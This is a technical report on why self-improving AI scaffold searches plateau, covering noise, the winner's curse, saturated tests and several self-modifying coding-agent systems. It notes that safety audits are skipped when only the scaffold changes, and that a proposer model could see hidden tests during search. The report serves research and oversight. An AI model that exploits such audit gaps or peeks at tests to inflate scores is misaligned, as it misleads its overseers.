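# When a self-improving AI system stops improving: telling a real limit from too little search, noisy scores and worn-out tests

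## What a flat improvement curve can and cannot show

Scaffold search improves an AI system without retraining the language model inside it, so the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, stay fixed. On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. To make it repair software or take a mathematics exam, engineers write a program around it that supplies instructions, runs tools, stores notes and calls the model again when needed. This program is the scaffold, which many authors call a harness. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) defines it as an executable program that coordinates model calls, keeps intermediate state and handles the tools. Because a scaffold is only text and code, another language model can rewrite it hundreds of times.

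Scores in such searches usually climb quickly and then level off. The frozen model may have reached its limit, but a levelling curve has several possible causes, and some of them have nothing to do with the model. The distinction matters for safety as well as engineering. As Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) point out in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, current safety frameworks schedule re-assessments around training events, so nobody re-examines a system whose scaffold alone has changed. This gap would be small if systems with frozen models were reliably near their limits.

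### The loop and its curve

The search is a loop of three steps. A proposer, usually a language model, writes a candidate change, such as a new prompt, a new tool, or a different way of checking answers. An evaluator runs the changed system on a set of tasks and returns a score, most often the share of tasks solved in a single attempt (pass@1). An acceptance rule then keeps or discards the candidate, and the proposer starts again from whatever the rule kept.

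In an experiment in *MLExpert* (2026), gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model with fixed weights, solves maths problems while a second, outer model edits the Python scaffold around it. The outer model may change the prompts, the calls (up to ten per problem), and how the scaffold checks answers, votes among them and extracts the final one. Each candidate scaffold attempts the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, three times. The outer model receives the overall accuracy, the number of calls and a cleaned summary of the errors. Each search lasts at most four hours or 1,000 steps. The experimenters then freeze the chosen scaffold and score it with fresh calls on the AIME problems of 2023, 2024 and 2026.

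The score on the 2025 problems is the in-loop score, which the search uses to choose between candidates. The problems from other years are held-out tasks, which the search did not use to propose or accept anything. The four hours and 1,000 steps are the search budget, which other researchers measure in candidates, evaluations, tokens or dollars. Two methods run at a matched budget when both use the same amount and receive the same feedback.

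Researchers usually plot a search as a best-so-far curve. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, write it as

$$M(t) = \max_{1 \le s \le t} f(x_s)$$

where $f(x_s)$ is the score of candidate number $s$. In words: the highest score among the first $t$ candidates. Imagine a search that starts at 40%. The third candidate scores 46%, the seventh 51%, the eighteenth 53%, the sixtieth 54%, and the hundred after that bring nothing better. Plotted, this is a staircase with ever lower steps and ever longer treads. It can never go down, since a bad candidate leaves the maximum where it was. A plateau is a long tread, whatever the cause.

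A best-so-far curve plots scores on the tasks used during the search, so careful experimenters also report a score on held-out tasks. For example, *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) uses the best-so-far pass rate on the training tasks to measure how far the search moved the scaffold, and the pass rate on held-out tasks to check whether the gain holds up.

### Five causes of a plateau

The curve may be flat because the frozen model can do no more. The model ceiling is the best true score that any scaffold could reach with that model on the given tasks. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues write it as $V^*(W)$, where $W$ stands for the weights, and they present its existence as an assumption, not a theorem. If such a ceiling exists, every search levels off at or below it, and only a change to the weights or the architecture can raise it. The assumption is plausible, but nobody can determine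 $V^*(W)$ from a finished search, because no search can try every scaffold.

Before that limit, the loop may reach a lower one, the search-space ceiling, which is the best true score it can reach by changing only what it is allowed to change. A loop that may edit only the prompt can do no better than the best prompt allows, even if a new tool would raise the score at once. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a script for running tests in isolation and reuses it in later rounds. The script lets the agent check patches it could not check before, with no change to the model. They also prove that running several workers and keeping the best answer reaches the best worker's ceiling, perhaps sooner, but cannot exceed it.

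An improvement curve can also go flat because the loop runs out of budget before the proposer writes one of the better scaffolds in the search space. Feeding earlier solutions back to the proposer as context can make this worse. *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) describes how these solutions can pull the proposer towards similar ones, making it less likely to write the best program than if it had seen only the task description. In the paper's diagnostic experiments with the small model Qwen3-8B, two evolutionary systems did worse than the bare model without a loop. In such cases, running the same loop for longer may not produce better candidates.

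The fourth cause is evaluation noise. A language model samples its output at random, so the same system gets a different score each time it is evaluated. An acceptance rule that relies on noisy scores will reject some real improvements and keep some useless changes that scored well by chance. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Resolution Hypothesis* that this is the usual reason for a stall, because proposers do write better candidates but the scores are too noisy to identify them.

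Finally, the test may have little left to measure. In a saturated test set, few valid tasks remain unsolved, so real gains hardly move the score, and a faulty task that rejects correct solutions looks the same as a hard one. Any score with a maximum eventually has this problem. A system that starts at 60% can gain at most 40 points in total, so its gains must shrink towards zero however much its underlying ability grows. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran a coding agent on 55 real software issues and found that the gain per round shrank, but they note that the remaining unsolved issues had also become fewer and harder. In 401 real development sessions, they also found that the amount of changed code fell steadily from one commit to the next. Human programmers showed the same pattern in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools. They say that the shape of the curve alone does not identify the cause.

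Changing one thing while leaving the rest alone, then measuring the score again, does separate the causes. The table gives the predicted result for each cause acting alone.

| Cause of the plateau | Stronger model, search run again | Wider search space | More candidates | Re-scoring the old candidates | New, valid, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model ceiling | Score rises | Stays flat | Stays flat | Scores hold | A new search flattens too |
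| Search-space ceiling | Usually rises | Score rises | Stays flat | Scores hold | A new search flattens too |
| Small search budget | Often rises | May rise or fall | Rises, ever more slowly | Scores hold | A new search still gains from more candidates |
| Evaluation noise | May rise, as erratically as before | Little true gain | In-loop score rises, true score hardly | Top scores drop, ranking changes | In-loop gains shrink or vanish |
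| Saturated or faulty tests | Hardly moves | Hardly moves | Hardly moves | Scores hold | Early and late candidates come apart |

A real search can suffer from two or three of these at once, so the pattern is rarely this clean. The column for the stronger model is also less useful than it looks, because the score tends to rise in four of the five rows. So a jump after a model upgrade is consistent with a model ceiling but does not establish one.

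Upgrading the model without searching again can mislead in the other direction too, because a low score can reflect a poor fit between the old scaffold and the new model. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* kept the finished scaffolds and the held-out tasks and replaced only the model that did the tasks. One scaffold fed its entire scratchpad back to the model at every turn, with no limit on length. This worked with the original model because it wrote tersely. The replacement wrote more, and at its highest effort setting the scaffold returned no output on 99 of 372 tasks.

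Re-scoring can separate a poor proposer from an acceptance rule that misses good proposals. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) evaluates candidates on additional data, including candidates that the loop rejected. If several rejected candidates turn out to be real improvements, the proposer was producing good candidates but the loop lacked the evidence to accept them. If there is too little additional data, the results will be too uncertain to tell the two causes apart.

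### Flattening without any ceiling

How flat should a curve be when nothing at all is wrong? Suppose that the proposer learns nothing from one round to the next, so that each candidate is an independent draw from one fixed distribution of scores. The last of $n$ draws is equally likely to hold any rank among them, so it is a new best with probability $1/n$. The expected number of new bests in $n$ draws (the first draw counts as one) is therefore

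$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$$

The expected number of new bests is about 2.9 after 10 candidates, 5.2 after 100 and 7.5 after 1,000. The 90 candidates after the first 10 add a little over two, and so do the next 900.

Ned Glick's *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* (1978) works out how often random draws set new records, using Vancouver's rainfall as an example. After 100 draws, the chance that the next 100 bring no new best is one half, because the highest of the 200 is as likely to lie in the first hundred as in the second. The same argument gives the chance of any dry spell. Suppose a research team stops its search when 20 candidates in a row have failed to improve on the best. After 100 candidates, the chance that the next 20 all fail is 100/120, or 83%, even if there is no ceiling on improvement. Glick's median wait is 4 draws between the second record and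 the third, then 10, 26, 69 and 183, each roughly 2.7 times as long as the one before.

None of this depends on the shape of the distribution. *On the Mathematical Theory of Records* (Stepanov, 2021) credits Alfréd Rényi with the general result that, for independent draws from any continuous distribution, the $n$th is a record with probability $1/n$. So the number and spacing of new bests are statistically the same whether or not scores have an upper limit, and counting them cannot reveal a ceiling. Only the sizes of the steps depend on the distribution. For the bell curve, which has no upper limit, the expected best lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean after 10 draws, 2.51 after 100 and 3.24 after 1,000. It keeps rising forever, but on an ordinary plot it soon looks flat.

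A working loop builds on its successes, so the whole distribution of candidates should shift upwards as it runs. Independent random draws are therefore a useful baseline. Glick notes that athletes break records far more often than the weather does, because athletes have been getting better, and that 100 random draws have a less than 5% chance of producing 10 or more record highs. A search with a dozen new bests in its first 100 candidates is thus probably improving. Five is about the average for blind sampling, though it does not prove that the search was blind. Noise alone does not invalidate this test, because true quality plus independent noise is still one fixed distribution. Ties do distort it somewhat. On a 60-task test, scores move in steps of 1.7 points, so many candidates tie and blind sampling produces even fewer strict new bests than the formula gives.

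### Rising without any progress

The opposite error is to mistake a chance rise in scores for improvement. In the simplest case, the system solves each task with probability one half, independently of the others. The standard error of its score, meaning the typical distance between one measured score and the long-run average, is then $\sqrt{0.25/n}$ for $n$ tasks, or about 6.5 percentage points on 60 tasks and 2.2 on 500.

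Suppose a loop writes 20 candidates that are all exactly as good as the one it started from, with a true success rate of 50%, and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, that score is 1.87 standard errors too high, which is about 12 points on a test of 60 tasks and 4 points on a test of 500. On the 60-task test, the best score so far climbs from 50% to around 62% in a few steps of decreasing size, then levels off. The curve looks like a successful search that reached a limit, even though no candidate was better than the original.

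A system solves some real tasks nearly every time and others never, and these tasks add almost nothing to the noise in its score. A task with success probability $p$ contributes a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a coin flip but under 0.05 at 95%. Take an invented test of 500 tasks, of which the system always solves 300, never solves 125 and solves the other 75 half the time. Its average score is 67.5%, with a standard deviation of only about 0.9 points between runs. On the larger real benchmarks, the noise measured from repeated runs is also well below the coin-flip figure.

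That smaller number measures only how far the score would move if the same system took the same test again. A claim about software repair or mathematics in general needs a second error term for the choice of tasks, because another 500 tasks from the same source would contain more easy ones or fewer. In the invented example, this second term is about 1.9 points of standard error, and the two combined come to 2.1. Re-scoring the same 500 tasks a hundred times would shrink the first term almost to nothing but leave the second unchanged. When two scaffolds take the same test, much of the task error cancels in the comparison between them, but not in a claim about how either would do on other tasks.

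Repeating the whole search adds another source of variation, because two runs of one method produce different final scaffolds, whose true quality may differ. Zeng and colleagues separate this run-to-run variance, $\tau^2$, from the evaluation noise, $\sigma^2$, and show that the variance of a single reported score is the sum of the two. Scoring one scaffold many times reduces the effect of $\sigma$ but gives no information about $\tau$. Only $\sigma$ matters when comparing two particular scaffolds, but a comparison of search methods has to account for both.

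Statistical power is the probability that a comparison will detect a true difference of a given size. Researchers commonly ask for 80%, which means that they accept missing one such difference in five. The formula that Zeng and colleagues use for the number of independent runs per method is

$$N \ge 2\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta}}{\Delta}\right)^2 (\tau^2 + \sigma^2)$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference and the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84 for the usual 5% threshold and 80% power. They collected 171 results from nine papers and found that the new method led its strongest rival by a median of 3.4 points, so that is a realistic $\Delta$ to try. For two fixed scaffolds $\tau$ drops out. With coin-flip tasks, detecting 3.4 points then takes 57 scorings of each scaffold on a 60-task test, or 7 on a 500-task test. Either way it is about 3,400 task attempts per scaffold. Lopsided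 tasks bring the number down, perhaps by a lot, but the *MLExpert* search gave each candidate 90 attempts, and many loops score a candidate once. At that level of power, a run of rejected candidates is weak evidence that no better scaffold was among them.

### The winner's curse

Work on AI search mostly calls the inflation of the best score the winner's curse, a name from economics. Thaler (1988) traces the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who wrote about it in 1971. When many companies bid for the same oil field, the winner tends to be the one whose estimate was the most over-optimistic. The version that applies to scaffold search doesn't require competing bidders. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a single decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn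 out worse than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased on its own. Choosing introduces the bias, because options with lucky estimates are more likely to rank first.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options have equal true value and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The option with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by 0.85 on average. The shortfall shrinks as the true values move apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 correction replaced figures from a faulty simulation. With true values one standard deviation apart, the average shortfall is 0.54, up from 0.22 in the original paper, and the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the shortfall is 0.07. Candidates in a scaffold search are seldom that far apart because most are small edits of one another,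 so their expected shortfall is near the high end of this range.

To find how much of a rise is luck, one can compute the curve that equally good candidates would have produced. Zeng and colleagues did this for 100 short instruction texts ("skills") that a proposer had written for an agent working at a computer's command line. They plotted the estimated success rate of the best text for each task against the number of texts to choose from. The rate rose from 49.2% with one text to 61.8% with all 100. They then drew the same curve for 100 hypothetical texts of identical quality, processed in the same way, and it ended about 3.4 points lower. So about nine of the 12.6 points would have appeared even if the texts had been equally good. The other 3.4 points reflect real differences between the texts, and are the part a perfect selector could have kept.

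A lucky accepted score also helps produce the plateau that follows. Suppose the loop on the 60-task test has stored a score of 37 out of 60 for a scaffold whose true rate is 50%. That is about the score the best of 20 equally good candidates would get. The proposer now writes a scaffold with a true rate of 55%. It must solve at least 38 tasks to replace the stored one, which happens about one time in eight. The other seven times, the loop rejects the improvement and the curve stays flat at 37 out of 60, which is higher than either scaffold's true rate.

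Scoring the stored scaffold again removes the inflation that came from choosing it for its high score, because the new noise is independent of that choice. But evaluations cost money, so a loop that scores every candidate many times can test fewer candidates on the same budget. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* reports that guiding the search and choosing the final scaffold have different evaluation needs. Sparse feedback was enough to keep the search productive, but removing feedback entirely did substantial damage. Choosing the final scaffold benefited from evaluations used only for that purpose.

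## Coding agents that rewrite their own scaffold

A coding agent is a language model whose scaffold lets it read, edit and run the files of a software project. The scaffold is also a software project, so the agent can work on its own code, which makes one program both the system under test and the proposer. Research groups have built several such loops since 2025. Most of their curves could be explained by two or three of the causes in the table above, and one curve went flat because the program kept failing.

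### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. The 2025 system uses a test score instead of a proof. Its starting agent was deliberately simple. It ran on a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, with one tool for shell commands and another that could view or overwrite only whole files.

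Each iteration begins with a choice of parent from an archive of earlier agents. OpenAI's o1 model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then writes that improvement into a copy of its own code, and the copy takes the tests. The archive keeps every child that compiles and can still edit code, however low it scores. Scores matter only for the choice of parents, where agent $i$ has the weight

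$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

with $\alpha_i$ its score and $n_i$ the number of its working children. An agent at 50% with no children has a weight of 0.5, and one at 20% has 0.047, so the loop picks the stronger agent about ten times as often. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight is 0.05 and the two are about level.

The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Running all 500 for every candidate would have cost too much, so each new agent first tried 10 tasks. If it could still edit code, it tried 50 more. An agent that solved over 40% of those 60 and ranked in the archive's top two then tried another 140. After 80 iterations, the best score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The agents' additions included viewing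 files by line, editing by replacing a chosen piece of text, making several attempts per task, and using a model call to choose between the attempts.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part removed or changed. Some of these runs used Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, and the search used 50 of them.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) | Candidates that could still edit code | Cost of the SWE-bench run |
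|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% | about $22,000 |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% | about $10,000 |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% | not given | not given |
| No archive, builds on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% | about $10,000 |

When the starting agent wrote every change, scores rose early and then tapered off. The model, tasks and editable code were the same as in the full system, so if the full system's 50.0% is sound, the 39.0% reached here was not the limit of the model or the search space. A simpler explanation is that the starting agent was bad at proposing changes, since two in three of its candidates failed to work. This run produced about 26 working candidates out of 80, against 41 for the full system, and spent less than half as much. Because the budgets differed, we can't tell from these results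 whether the full system did better because its proposals were better or because it had more of them.

Evaluation noise probably doesn't account for the 11-point gap, since the standard error on 200 tasks, each with a 50% chance of passing, is 3.5 points. Run-to-run variance is harder to rule out, because the SWE-bench curve comes from one run. Zhang and colleagues repeated the search only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If SWE-bench runs vary about as much, the gap is real. Nobody has checked this with three full SWE-bench runs, which would cost about $66,000.

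A good part of the rise carries over to other tasks, but not all of it. The search set no SWE-bench tasks aside, and o1 could see the hidden tests for the tasks it diagnosed, although Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no hard-coded answers. On Polyglot, the starting agent scored 14.0% on the 50 search tasks and 14.2% on all 225, while the final agent scored 38.0% and 30.7%, so the gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5. The winner's curse could produce this drop, as could changes that suited those 50 tasks in particular. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, although its search included no Polyglot tasks.

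With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, no more than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the evolved scaffold solved 59.5%. Around 20% was therefore a limit of the starting scaffold. It is unknown whether the evolved scaffold's 50.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was near that model's limit, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving.

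### Iterations or CPU-hours

Zhang and colleagues plot their results by iteration, but some iterations cost far more than others. They estimate that running 60 SWE-bench tasks costs $350. At that rate, an agent that fails after 10 tasks costs about $58 to evaluate, and one that reaches all 200 costs about $1,170. Ten agents in a row that fail after 10 tasks make a long flat stretch on the plot, but together they cost about half as much to evaluate as one agent that reaches all 200.

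*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2025) plots accuracy against CPU-hours. Its method tests agents one task at a time and can return to an old agent whenever it looks promising. It creates a new agent only when the number of attempts so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 attempts, that allows about 55 agents, with an average of 15 attempts each. The Darwin Gödel Machine spends 60 attempts on every working agent, so 800 would cover at most 13.

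Wang and colleagues gave each method 800 evaluations, the same starting agent and the same models, with OpenAI's GPT-5 writing the changes and the smaller GPT-5-mini solving the tasks. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks of the Darwin Gödel Machine's first two stages, the starting agent scored 40%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% in 517 CPU-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% in 1,231. This is the basis for the claim that the newer method needs 2.38 times less computing. Both methods used the same number of evaluations, however, and their final scores differed by two tasks. The saving comes from scheduling, because allocated CPU-hours include the time a reserved processor spends waiting, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine starts a new job on each processor as soon as the last one finishes.

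The Darwin Gödel Machine also had a much smaller budget here than in its original experiment, where 41 working agents made at least 60 attempts each, for a total of about 2,500 evaluations. Its curve in this comparison therefore covers only a short search. The comparison also gives one score per method and no spread between runs, so a two-task lead is weak evidence about which search is better.

Wang and colleagues suggest another way a search can stall. The agent with the best score does not always have the best descendants, so a loop that favours high scorers may use its budget on a family that stops improving. Their method rates each agent by the pooled results of its whole family. On the SWE-bench tasks, the correlation between an agent's rating and the best score its descendants reached was 0.78 for the family rating, 0.44 for the ratings used by the Self-Improving Coding Agent (an earlier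 system) and 0.29 for those used by the Darwin Gödel Machine. These figures give more weight to agents with more evaluations. Without the weights they are 0.51, 0.44 and 0.41, so much of the advantage may come from pooling more data, which reduces noise.

A search ten times as long, with 8,000 evaluations on all 500 tasks and a better starting agent, raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks, shares 93 tasks with that search. On the other 207, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, or 11 tasks, which is a little under two thirds of the percentage-point gain measured during the search. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 in the finished scaffold then raised the score on those 207 tasks to 47.8%, a larger gain than the whole search had produced on them.

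### A search that stopped working

The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison built in 2025, also edits its own code. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, its SWE-bench curve ends at 50.0%. After 360 of its 800 evaluations, SICA began sending the language model requests longer than the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. The errors recurred, and no further self-modification succeeded.

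On a best-so-far curve, this failure looks like a real limit. A second plot beneath the score curve, showing the number of valid candidates, would reveal the break. On Polyglot, where SICA used other models, it completed all 800 evaluations and its score rose from 20.3% to 25.4%.

SICA always builds on its best agent so far, a separate weakness that can also affect a working run. Zhang and colleagues imitated this method in one version of their system, which finished about ten points below the full system on SWE-bench. When a loop follows a single line of descent, an early edit shapes every later one, and a useful branch that scored slightly lower is permanently lost. The full system keeps an archive meant to prevent this. The ancestors of its final agent include two, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored below their own parents, and a rule that accepted only improvements would have discarded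 both. Some of those dips may have been noise, but then the rule would have discarded good agents by mistake.

### Three methods within two tasks of each other

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, describe ELITE, a method that uses no scores in its search loop and never runs a candidate there on a benchmark task. In each of ten generations, ELITE writes seven separate programs, each a different improvement to the same parent agent. Automatic checks discard programs that don't compile or load. The model then reads the surviving code, picks the parts that work together, and writes them into one new agent, which replaces the parent if it passes a stricter set of checks.

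An experiment compared ELITE with both Gödel machines on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks in existing codebases. All three methods started with the same scaffold and used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to solve tasks and to rewrite the scaffold. The starting agent solved 36 of the 60 tasks, or 60%. Over three runs, ELITE averaged 85.6%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%.

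| Method | Tasks solved in each run (of 60) | Task evaluations during search | Tokens | Hours | API cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELITE | 52, 51, 51 | 0 | 80 million | 4.9 | $8 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 52, 51, 53 | 810 | 2,900 million | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 52, 53, 54 | 800 | 2,100 million | 15.7 | $30 |

The resource columns show that the comparison depends heavily on which resource is on the horizontal axis. The Darwin Gödel Machine took 2.8 times as many hours as the Huxley-Gödel Machine, but cost only 1.5 times as much and used 1.4 times as many tokens, for nearly the same number of evaluations. Part of the difference in hours comes from settings, since one method ran a single self-modification at a time and the other shared 20 parallel workers between its jobs. Ren and colleagues say that they did not match the budgets.

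Each task is worth 1.7 points, so ELITE finished two thirds of a task behind one rival and one and two thirds behind the other. If the spread of these runs is accurate, the formula from the previous section implies that reliably detecting the larger gap would take about 4 runs per method, and the smaller about 24. Both numbers are rough because three runs are too few to estimate the spread well. The order of the three methods on this test is therefore still largely uncertain.

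Two variants of ELITE scored above 87% on the same 60 tasks with the same model, so a shared model ceiling at around that level probably doesn't explain why the three methods finished so close together. One variant wrote nine candidates per generation instead of seven and averaged 88.9% over three runs. The other scored each generation's seven candidates on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best, and its single run reached 91.7%, or 55 tasks. That result may be due to luck or overfitting, since the same agent did worse than the starting agent on Polyglot. Still, if there is a ceiling, it is probably a few tasks above where the three methods stopped.

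A worn-out test is a more plausible explanation. The agents solved about 52 of the 60 tasks, and some of the remaining eight may be faulty, a problem with SWE-bench Pro that a later section covers. Ren and colleagues also ran ELITE with Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model on general benchmarks, and its score rose from 71.7% to 83.3%, no higher than the DeepSeek agents' scores. This was a single run that started from a different scaffold, but the result is what one would expect if the last tasks were out of reach for reasons unrelated to the model.

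The test cannot be worn out for every model, however. With Qwen-3.7-Plus, the starting agent solved 33.3% of the tasks, and the methods finished at 45.6%, 50.0% and 48.3%, again within three tasks of one another. About half the tasks were still unsolved, and DeepSeek agents could solve most of them. The finishing level therefore depended on the model. But the model also proposed the changes to the scaffold, and a weaker model may write worse changes as well as solve fewer tasks with a given scaffold.

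Another, simpler reason for a close finish is that most of the gain was easy to find. Ren and colleagues later scored the intermediate agents from one DeepSeek run. In the first generation that produced an accepted agent, six of the seven separate changes each lifted the score from 60.0% to between 76.7% and 83.3%. The combined agent scored 81.7%, and the rest of the run added only 5 points. Any reasonable search would have picked up the first 20 points. Five of the ten generations changed nothing, three because the model failed to produce a usable set of proposals and two because the checks rejected the combined agent. These were procedural failures, like SICA's, though the loop recovered from some of them.

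Results on the other two benchmarks suggest differences between the agents that did not show up on the 60 tasks. Ren and colleagues scored the finished agents on 50 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, which no method had used in its search. The starting agent scored 64.0% on both, and ELITE reached 73.3% and 69.3%. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored 63.3% and 62.7%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 65.3% and 64.7%, so almost none of their large gains on SWE-bench Pro carried over. Both had used scores on the 60 tasks to steer the search, and ELITE had not, which could explain the contrast. However, the original Darwin Gödel Machine experiment found good transfer, though its starting agent was much weaker and had more room for general improvements.

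Ren and colleagues have nine finished DeepSeek agents, three per method. A modest experiment, not yet run, would score each agent several times on a few hundred valid SWE-bench Pro tasks outside the original 60. The results would largely distinguish the possible explanations. If the 60 tasks were worn out or the Gödel machines had over-fitted to them, the methods' scores would diverge on the new tasks. If the differences were noise, the ranking would change from one scoring to the next. If all nine agents scored about the same with a narrow margin of error, a shared ceiling would become plausible, and the next step would be a longer search on the larger set.

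### Cheaper judgements per candidate

Ren and colleagues avoided evaluation costs by giving up scores. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) kept some scores and added a cheaper signal. In its Polyglot experiments, writing one candidate cost about $0.12, while running it on 50 tasks with OpenAI's o3-mini cost $6.00 and took 2.6 CPU-hours. The system, SIFT, has a language model compare each new agent's code with up to ten strong earlier agents, at about 4 cents per comparison. It fits a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn wins and losses into a ranking, in which agent $i$, with strength $\theta_i$, beats agent $j$ with probability $\theta_i/(\theta_i+\theta_j)$. SIFT uses the ranking to help decide which agents to build on and which to evaluate first, so the search can continue while slow evaluations are still running.

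SIFT also got past an earlier plateau. The Darwin Gödel Machine had brought o3-mini from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot set in 80 iterations. SIFT started with the same agent and solving model and reached 35.1% within 30 iterations. Three further runs ended between 32.0% and 35.6%. All four runs beat 30.7%, so that score was not the limit of o3-mini or of what edits to the agent's code could achieve. However, SIFT used different models from the original experiment to propose and judge changes, and a single SIFT run without a judge reached only 29.8%. The improvement may therefore be due as much to newer models writing and choosing the changes as to the search method. Fu and colleagues give the price of the 35.1% run as $150 in one place and about $87 in another. Both figures are far below $22,000, though most of that difference comes from using a cheaper benchmark and model.

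SIFT's only advantage over the Huxley-Gödel Machine is that it uses less CPU time. With a small Qwen model solving the tasks, SIFT scored 31.1% on the full Polyglot set in 224 CPU-hours, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 30.5% in 347, a difference of little more than one task out of 225. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the search score overstated the progress. The best score rose from 16% to 38% on the 50 search tasks but from 20.0% to 31.1% on all 225, half the gain.

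Fu and colleagues ran SIFT on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and the top scorer's gain disappeared on retesting. The search used 50 of the tasks, of which the starting agent solved 14 and the top scorer solved 19. They then ran both agents three times on all 89 tasks, with the benchmark's longer time limits. The starting agent solved 26.0 tasks on average and the top scorer solved 25.0. The top scorer's main new feature, a routine for checking answers and trying again, was switched off by default. Another agent had solved 18 of the 50 tasks, but the judge ranked it first after reading the code, and it averaged 32.7 on the full set. A rule that kept only the highest score would have missed this improvement. A later section discusses whether judges are reliable enough to make such choices.

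## Mathematical bounds where every search method stops at the same value

Noise made it hard to explain most of the plateaus in the coding-agent searches. Some mathematical problems have no scoring noise because a short program can score each candidate exactly. In one circle-packing problem, the task is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The checker takes a candidate's list of centres and radii, confirms that no circles overlap and adds up the radii. It returns the same total every time, so the best score is not inflated by the winner's curse. Results still vary between runs because chance affects which candidates a search produces.

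Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the best-known system for such problems, keeps a population of programs and has language models rewrite the better ones. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, mostly used it to write programs that look for an answer within a time limit, so a single model call can lead to a search through millions of constructions. The finished program contains no language model. The frozen model affects which programs AlphaEvolve is likely to find, but the highest possible score depends only on the mathematics and the kind of answer the checker accepts.

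### Two simple baselines

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests whether the machinery in code-evolution systems is worth having. Each method got $20 of model calls for each of nine problems from the original AlphaEvolve paper. Every method used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same sparse prompts. Because AlphaEvolve is closed, the paper uses ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system with tens of settings.

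The first baseline, independent random sampling, sends the model the same prompt repeatedly, runs every program it writes and keeps the best result. The model gets no feedback from earlier programs, so the results are independent draws, as in the record-breaking calculation earlier in this report.

Their other baseline, sequential conditioned sampling, starts with 20 independent programs. For each later generation of 20, the prompt also contains three programs from the generation before, with their scores. The method picks the three at random from those that ran without errors, so it never favours high scorers. After ten generations it starts again from nothing, and it does this six times. (How best to divide a budget between fresh starts and longer runs, which Oved and colleagues measured, is a question for the next section.)

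In all nine problems, a program must output a list of numbers, such as the coordinates of points or the heights of a step function.

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
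| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Max–min distance ratio, 16 points | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
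| Circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

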